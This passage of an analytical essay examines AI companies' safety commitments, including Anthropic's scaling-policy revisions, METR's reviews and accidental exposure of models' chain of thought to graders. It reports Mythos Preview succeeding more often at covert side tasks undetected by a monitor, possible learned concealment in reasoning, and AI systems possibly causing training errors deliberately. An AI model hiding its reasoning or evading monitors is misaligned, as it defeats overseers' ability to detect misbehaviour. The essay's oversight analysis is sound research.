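A long clean record under the present priorities can push f₀ towards zero, but it doesn't change the second term, c × f₁. If c is 10 per cent and f₁ is 20 per cent, both invented figures, the chance of a leak next year is at least 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, however long the record. An assessor with no idea how the company would behave under changed priorities could be more cautious and assume, as Littlewood and Strigini suggest, that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its assessment is false. That would set f₁ to 100 per cent and raise the minimum to 10 per cent.

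A similar calculation applies to airliners. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, supposed that 90 per cent of newly certified designs have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and that the other 10 per cent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new design then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that risk figures should explicitly include this possibility, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where earlier assessments were badly wrong.

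But safe flights soon bring the airliner's figure down. A design that crashes once in 100 flights has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 without an accident, so 500 safe flights nearly rule out a crash rate that high. Those flights can reveal a design flaw because it would have been there from the first one. Another 500 clean runs under the present managers wouldn't reveal the company's change of priorities, because it is still in the future.

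An old company has probably been through such changes already, and if its safeguard survived them, that is a good reason to lower f₁. But each change then counts as one trial, not each run. At the same 95 per cent standard, three survived changes rule out only values of f₁ above 63 per cent. The assessor will learn more by examining who can switch the safeguard off and what they would gain by it.

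### Lowering the floor

A company can reduce f₁ by making the safeguard depend less on people staying interested in it. Suppose it installs an automatic check that reads every grader input in every run and halts the run if it finds reasoning. The safeguard can then no longer lapse just because managers lose interest and forget about it, since somebody has to remove the check. If that cuts f₁ from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the floor falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Like any safeguard, the check needs an alarm that sounds when someone disables the check.

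A second layer helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. For instance, one filter could look for the marker at the start of the reasoning, and another could compare the text with the model's stored reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety monitors simple and as independent as possible of the main system. They also cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safeguard.

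Fast detection lets a company make a promise it can keep even after a mistake. The first leak breaks the promise "No grader will ever see the reasoning." But the company can still keep the promise "We will never release a model trained on scores from leaked reasoning" if it finds the leak before release and goes back to a copy of the model saved before the leak. If it finds the leak within an hour, it loses an hour of training, but if it takes a month, it has to throw away a month's work and will be much more tempted to keep the model. New training software deserves particular caution. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of system gradually, so that the risk stays acceptable while evidence of safe operation builds up.

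Near misses provide evidence without the harm. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the software lets reasoning through five times, and the automatic check catches it every time. Five catches are weak evidence that the check is reliable, since it could still miss up to 45 per cent of leaks. So the engineers plant 300 leaks, and the check catches them all, which supports a miss rate below 1 in 100. The chance of an uncaught leak in any one run is then roughly 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. The company would have needed about 60,000 clean runs to support that figure without this evidence. The estimate assumes that real leaks are no harder to catch than planted ones, so the engineers should model the planted leaks on the five real ones. They can do that only if whoever was on duty recorded the details of each leak, even though the check caught it.

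## How do AI companies decide what they can promise?

Companies have to decide what to promise before they have much of this evidence, and often before they have built the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has documented its decisions unusually well. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In the biggest revision, in February 2026, it withdrew a promise to stop developing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic says that one company acting alone might never have been able to meet the old policy's most demanding requirements. Critics reply that Anthropic could always have stopped development but no longer wanted to.

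### Promises that begin with "if"

The early versions consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, as it explains in its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

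Anthropic was supposed to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, so it could keep its promise either by building the safeguards or by not building the model.

An if-then commitment can fail in either half. The company may not recognise that a model has reached the level, or it may recognise this and do nothing. For a model that has reached the level, let R mean that the company recognises it, and A that the company then adds the safeguards or stops. The chance that the promise works as intended is

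P(R) × P(A|R).

Anthropic found it harder than expected to recognize when a model posed a biological risk. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

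Anthropic's commitment to pause if a model had dangerous capabilities also made the company less likely to conclude that a model had them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes this from inside the company. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He says there was enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring otherwise would have required a pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove it.

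Suppose P(R) is 0.5 and P(A|R) is 0.8 under a strict policy, so the promise works 40 per cent of the time. A milder policy might raise P(R) to 0.9, because the company would lose less by being honest. The promise would then work 45 per cent of the time if P(A|R) fell to 0.5, but only 27 per cent if it fell to 0.3. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how much the company still does once nothing forces it to stop.

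### What it took to reach ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and reports that ASL-3 "did prove feasible". Some of these safeguards are classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Others are security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal.

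Karnofsky's description of the work is good evidence of organisational capability. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, then keep them cheap, fast and up to date. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people had more pressing work. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated largely because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it.

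The security half of the claim is weaker, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it activated it. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Before then, ASL-3 security had to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the classifiers than from a theft by one of a few skilled employees.

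That may well be right, but it changes what "feasible" refers to. According to Karnofsky, an adviser to Anthropic, some staff thought they had to stop even technically sophisticated colleagues from stealing weights those colleagues had permission to use. He considers that unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without some of the controls it built. So Anthropic has shown only that the lower standard was feasible.

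The classifiers have a separate reliability problem. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If the gap fell between May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, and July 2026, when the report's coverage ended, it must have been open in February 2026, when Anthropic announced that the safeguards had proved feasible without knowing that one of them had a gap. A gap in one layer doesn't mean that every layer failed, but a company can be able to build a safeguard and still be unable to tell whether it is working.

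### Keeping out a hostile state

Anthropic's main example of a safeguard that one company can't achieve comes from RAND, an American research institute. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attack that each should withstand:

- **SL1:** attempts by amateurs.
- **SL2:** opportunistic attacks by professional hackers.
- **SL3:** attacks by criminal syndicates and by insiders.
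- **SL4:** routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which mostly belong to states.
- **SL5:** the operations to which those same organisations give top priority.

Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This is strong evidence that a company would currently fail to reach SL5 however hard it tried, which would make its P(S|T) low. A change in its executives' attitudes would not raise that probability much.

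However, Anthropic also stopped planning to reach SL4 on its own, and RAND's verdict on SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the old policy's ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, which now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

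For attacks by states in general, the evidence is mostly Karnofsky's own judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such strong security by then unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect would be similar, perhaps by offering its models only in very limited settings. He may be right, but his claim is of a different kind from RAND's. He means that Anthropic couldn't both protect its weights from states and keep developing models quickly, much as Southwood's speaker meant that the economy couldn't become carbon-neutral without higher petrol prices.

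The original goals had little to do with what anyone could achieve. Karnofsky says that he and others worked out what would keep the risk low and made that the target. He assumed that the companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't. A commenter on his post reports repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that security against state hackers was out of reach, and that the company would rewrite the standard before it had to meet it. By the commenter's account, nearly all of the employees dismissed this.

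### What the new policy promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company expects to do from what it thinks the world needs. The details below come from version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Part of the policy | Example | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as a company | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Anthropic expects to do this whatever its competitors do |
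| Recommendations for the industry | Security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons | Anthropic will argue for this but won't promise to do it alone |
| Safety roadmap | Get better at finding ways round its own classifiers than outside testers are | A public goal that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Risk reports | Publish an overall assessment of risk every three to six months | Required, but Anthropic makes the assessment |
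| Competitor clauses | Delay a dangerous model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Binding only in the stated circumstances |

The roadmap reverses how Anthropic used to set goals. Karnofsky says that for each goal in the roadmap, the company asked who would have to take part and whether those people thought they could do it. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster if he were trying for a personal best than if he were trying for the world record. A company choosing a promise about its graders could likewise ask the engineers who maintain the training software whether they think they can keep it before announcing anything.

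In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find at least as many serious ways around its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success, which is about as close as companies come to publishing an estimate of P(S|T). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

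That is a good sign, though Anthropic judged its own result. A company that chooses goals it expects to achieve should achieve most of them, so a high score may show only that it forecasts well. Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. Anyone can check this by comparing the old roadmaps, which the company keeps online.

In its risk reports, Anthropic must say how dangerous its models are in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It may still go ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to the existing risk. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body outside management that helps choose directors) must both approve the report.

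Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Otherwise, it requires review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the resources effectively available for training would normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold.

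Anthropic has had trouble settling this definition and changed it in April and July 2026. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. As Zinner says, both statements can be true. But the automatic requirement for outside review applies when a *model* crosses the threshold, so a finding about future models may not trigger it.

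### When Anthropic says it would wait

Under the competitor clauses, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

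These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, which is too low to count as strong evidence. If Anthropic also can't rule out that one of the four is close behind, neither clause applies. Karnofsky says the clauses signal the company's intentions but don't solve the coordination problem, because it's very hard to know what competitors are doing.

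The old policy also had an exception based on competitors' actions, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

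So the promise was never unconditional, but Williams and Freund identify an important difference between the old policy and the new one. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic therefore stays with the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones. Thiokol's head of engineering noticed the same kind of reversal the night before the Challenger launch, when he had to prove that the rocket wasn't ready rather than that it was.

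### Could not or would not?

Anthropic's old promise was, roughly, not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could keep that promise even if adequate safeguards were impossible, by not training or releasing the model.

People who say that one company couldn't keep the promise are usually thinking of task G, while people who say that Anthropic became unwilling to keep it are thinking of task M. The philosophical accounts give different answers for the two tasks.

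| Account | Achieving SL5 security alone | Not building the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional account | Not feasible, because the company would probably fail if it tried | Feasible, because a company that kept trying to refrain would almost certainly succeed |
| Incentives account | Not feasible, because no reward would make success likely | Feasible, because some incentive would probably move its leaders |

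The competitor clauses support the bottom right-hand entry. In them, Anthropic names circumstances in which it would delay, so its leaders can evidently choose to delay. In version 3.1, it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic therefore differs from the company whose two founders block each other's proposals, and from Alarice, who can't decide to play "Chopsticks" however long she deliberates.

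An AI company would find it hard to sustain a pause for years. Staff and investors might leave, and even a small chance each quarter of abandoning the pause adds up. These difficulties are a reason to predict that the company would give up, as Janna gave up on her ethical investments, but they don't show that it would be unable to continue.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company paused alone, the danger to everyone could increase, not that it couldn't pause. This is because the least careful companies would then decide how fast the technology advanced, and the company that paused would fall too far behind to contribute much to safety research or the public good. Karnofsky adds that there may be a very wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it's dangerous. He thinks a company that paused in that gap would look deluded and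 encourage its competitors. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't want to commit to it in advance.

If this argument is correct, the old promise was bad but feasible. Anthropic can't appeal to "ought implies can", because it could have kept the promise, so it has to show that it shouldn't have. That depends on hard questions about how competitors and governments would react, and Williams and Freund disagree with Karnofsky about one of them. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and could have spurred others to act.

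Karnofsky also predicts that no leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. This is an estimate of P(T), and a regulator should take it seriously when deciding whether to rely on such promises. But the prediction doesn't excuse the companies, just as laziness doesn't excuse the father in bed with his newspaper.

### Was it right to withdraw the promise?

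Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had about its promise to pause. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and then used the promise's exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. Williams and Freund prefer the last choice because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice.

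They reached this view after a rather negative first reaction, and they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public attention and perhaps a response from regulators. A risk report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies accepting it will probably draw less. They also say Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability, both of which are well within its power.

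Other critics are more concerned that people had acted on the old promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he gives it credit for saying so in advance. The reader who commented on Karnofsky's post says that employees had explained more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies in his post that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he concedes that it was easy to think otherwise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

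This affects outsiders as well as the company's reputation, because an if-then commitment is useful to them only if they can plan around it. If Anthropic wanted to keep the right to change the commitment, it needed to say so as prominently as it made the promise.

Mowshowitz also reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. This is the bluntest version of the "would not" reading. The loss of trust is a real harm caused by the change, but it doesn't show whether a pause by one company would have helped.

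Events in the autumn of 2026 make Anthropic's argument harder to assess. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If those companies meant it, Anthropic was closer to the assurance about its competitors that it had lacked in February. Yet METR estimated that in October Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Both facts are consistent with a company that would slow down only if its competitors did, but also with one that supports a slowdown in principle and would not carry it out. An assessor could begin to determine which is true by asking what Anthropic has offered to do, by what date, and how its competitors could check.

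### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

Anthropic's competitors had reserved a similar freedom before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

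Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, makes looser commitments. It says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommends these safeguards for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic reached a similar position in 2026.

OpenAI's version is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the company has to announce that it is using the exception. Its requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer is less reassuring. If that developer's safeguards stopped 30 per cent of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could meet the requirement by stopping 31 per cent. The decision would then depend on OpenAI's judgement that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased, which it would be making when it had most to gain from a favourable answer.

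All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on their competitors' behaviour. This makes sense for a safeguard that is worthless unless every company has it. For instance, securing one model's weights does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company. It makes less sense for a safeguard that protects people from the developer's own model. A company that lets its graders see the chain of thought becomes less able to notice its own model's misbehaviour, whatever other companies do.

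### What METR could check

Anthropic sets its own goals and grades itself, so it matters a lot whether outsiders can tell if the grades are fair. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

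The reviews have found faults. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on the report alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

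METR's access to information varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR could therefore check whether the report's reasoning was coherent, but not whether its facts were true. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or delete any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a favorable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

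METR had much better access when it spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes METR's account of this access, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

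This evidence allowed METR to challenge one of Anthropic's judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, though on the basis of future models.

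But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the deletions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

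That is a reasonable defence, and it leaves the public relying on METR's competence and independence instead of Anthropic's word. A second reviewer with the same access would be safer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request outside reviews since April 2026, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the Trust hadn't used this power for the August report.

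METR's reviews have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research. They don't show whether the ASL-3 classifiers and security controls work, although maintaining those is Anthropic's firmest remaining promise about its safeguards. We know about the eleven-month gap in the classifiers because Anthropic reported it.

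## What happened when AI companies tried to secure a property?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all publicly admitted letting a grader see a model's chain of thought, mostly by accident. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues had already warned that people's ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning might be fragile, and advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

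### Three exposures at Anthropic

The earliest case concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, two months before that advice appeared. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, attributes the exposure to unclear priorities. The post relies on Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training scores. If so, it made no attempt to do so, and the case is no evidence about how an attempt would have gone.

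By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated exposure of the model's reasoning as a fault. A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of that model's training episodes (single attempts at a task), mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed the error and reported it in the document that accompanied the model.

The third case was much larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. Another error had let the reward code, the software that calculates the score, read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some of these episodes the reward code included preference models, which are trained to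 predict which answers people would prefer.

The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6. So when Anthropic reported the tiny leak in Opus 4.6, it had apparently missed a second one in the same model. Anthropic's update gives the 8 per cent figure only for Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research later used it for all three models. If the figure is right for Opus 4.6, the missed leak was at least 800 times the size of the reported one.

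Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but its results on one test, SHADE-Arena, are slightly concerning. In this test, a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. The error might have taught the model to keep things out of its reasoning, but a more capable model might be better at this anyway. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need a copy of the model trained without the error.

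In another, more reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. It could still have left things out, which is the more likely result of letting a grader read the reasoning.

Anthropic concluded that this and other process errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability. But it admitted that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

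### What a hundred samples would have found

Redwood Research argues that a cheap audit would probably have caught the larger error. Someone would have picked 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code received in each. If a share f of all episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples include at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98 per cent. The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error in Opus 4.6. The table also includes the share that OpenAI later found in one of its own models.

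| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | 29,956 |

The last column is the zero-failure bound again, with the auditor hoping to find a fault rather than hoping not to.

Instead of reading 30,000 random transcripts, an auditor can read one from each environment, a group of training tasks with its own code for setting and scoring them. If that code passes the reasoning to the grader, it will usually do so every time it runs. One transcript from each environment would then reveal the fault, however small the environment's share of training. For a company with 1,000 environments (an invented figure), 1,000 transcripts chosen this way could be more likely to reveal the fault than 30,000 random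 ones.

This wouldn't catch a fault that appears only late in a run. Redwood therefore suggests looking harder at the parts of training that influence the final model most, such as the end. If all the faulty episodes in the 0.01 per cent case fell in the last hundredth of training, they would make up 1 per cent of the episodes there. A sample of 100 of those episodes would have a 63 per cent chance of including a faulty one.

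The person reading the samples also has to know what counts as a fault. If she overlooks half of the exposed reasoning, she still has a 98 per cent chance of catching the 8 per cent error in 100 samples. But if nobody has told her that graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning, she could read all of it and report nothing. Redwood suspects that this kind of miscommunication may have persisted at Anthropic after Opus 4.

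Software could do some of the checking. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and seeing whether the score changes. A company could run this test on far more episodes than anyone could read. But the test could miss a grader that receives the reasoning if the changes happen not to affect its scores in the sample. A grader that is itself a language model may also score the same text differently on different occasions, which hides small effects. Searching the grader's input for reasoning avoids both problems, provided the search can recognise it.

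Redwood estimates that someone could have spotted the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses about another company's software. But even if the process would have taken twenty person-weeks to build, that would be a small effort for Anthropic, and refusing to do the work would be hard to defend under Britain's gross-disproportion test.

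Anthropic could have included the check in an existing review. Before training Mythos Preview, it examined its environments for ways a model could cheat and for instructions that didn't match the rewards. Anthropic reports that it found and fixed many faults this way, but that it missed some and hadn't measured how well the review worked. The review apparently either didn't cover exposed reasoning or didn't cover it well.

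### A failed attempt or a weak one?

The Mythos Preview leak shouldn't be read as a measurement of P(S|T). Redwood says that protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority for Anthropic, because its case for the model's safety didn't rely on it much. Anthropic supports this by saying that monitoring a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful. On this reading, Anthropic wanted to protect the chain of thought, but not enough to assign anyone to do it.

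An assessor might use the leak to update her estimate of how hard Anthropic tried. Suppose she starts out thinking a serious effort and a token effort equally likely, and assumes that a serious effort would avoid an error this large 90 per cent of the time and a token effort 30 per cent of the time. The probability of a serious effort and a leak is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and the probability of a token effort and a leak is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. After learning of the leak, she should put the chance that the effort was serious at 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5 per cent. She has learned a lot about how hard Anthropic tried, but nothing about whether a serious effort would avoid such an error 90 per cent of the time, because she assumed that figure.

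It isn't obvious who at Anthropic was trying to keep the reasoning from being exposed. Redwood's explanation, which it calls wild speculation, is that many groups build training environments in parallel, any of them can expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for preventing this. Suppose there are 50 groups and each has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the mistake. The chance that all 50 avoid it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A shared check that catches 95 per cent of the mistakes would cut each group's chance of an undetected mistake from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and raise the company's chance of having none to about 95 per cent.

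Every group in that example is competent, and having one person check everybody would help more than having more careful engineers. Some people at the company may also have cared a great deal about the property while others had never heard of it. If so, the company didn't meet Stemplowska's knowledge requirement for groups.

So "a weak attempt" is probably the right description of the Mythos Preview case, and the earlier error makes it less excusable. Once Anthropic had found one way that reasoning reached the graders, it had good reason to look for others. Redwood Research says Anthropic should have reworked its process then, at least for this fault.

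The fact that the leak affected a low-priority safeguard is at most a partial defence. Redwood doesn't treat these incidents as typical of how well Anthropic carries out safety work, because it thinks the company tries harder on the main parts of its safety plan. Redwood may be right about the effort, but Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers, which concerned one of its firmest promises. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the important safeguards are in good order just because the leak affected a less important one.

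Redwood worries mainly about later models. It expects companies to hand more of their development work to AI systems, which may overlook such errors or even cause them deliberately. A company that can't ensure its training goes to plan today will then find it harder. If such an error also corrupts a model's safety tests, the company may not realise that the model is dangerous.

To learn how likely a serious attempt is to succeed, an assessor needs a company that was known to be trying hard.

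### OpenAI searched its own records

OpenAI looked like that company. In the post that criticised Anthropic, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. Its evidence was that the models seemed quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave, and that Redwood had heard people at OpenAI were putting a lot of continuing effort into protecting the reasoning.

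OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when training has graded the chain of thought, and ran it on past training runs. The system found that graders had received the chain of thought during the training of several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

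So people at OpenAI were apparently trying hard, but the company still failed. If the property is that no grader *ever* sees the reasoning, OpenAI's P(S|T) was lower than an informed outsider had supposed. The effort showed only that OpenAI was trying, and Redwood's evidence was never strong enough to show that it had succeeded. We would expect models to write down bad intentions after clean training, but also after training with a leak that had little effect.

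Counting companies gives a rough idea of how hard it is to never have an exposure. With Google's case, described below, all three companies counted have had at least one known exposure. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to methods that had always succeeded also works for failures. After no successes in three tries, the next company's chance of success is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent. That figure is very crude because at least one of the companies wasn't clearly trying at first. We also know about these three because they looked and published what they found, so the count would miss a company that never looked.

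OpenAI does better in one respect, because its protection no longer depends on each group of engineers remembering the rule. Redwood thinks the scanner may well solve this problem at OpenAI. But OpenAI built it too late for the affected models. OpenAI would have broken even the weaker promise, never to *release* a model trained on scores from leaked reasoning, without anyone at the company knowing.

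### Did OpenAI's leak do any harm?

OpenAI investigated the leak and concluded that it was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood's review is a fairly well-informed outside opinion, because Redwood saw a draft before publication and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. It also found that a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can work out what a model is doing, stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

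OpenAI also reported several experiments in which it graded a model's reasoning during training and the properties it measured hardly changed. In all but one of them, the grading affected more samples than it had in the training of any of the released models.

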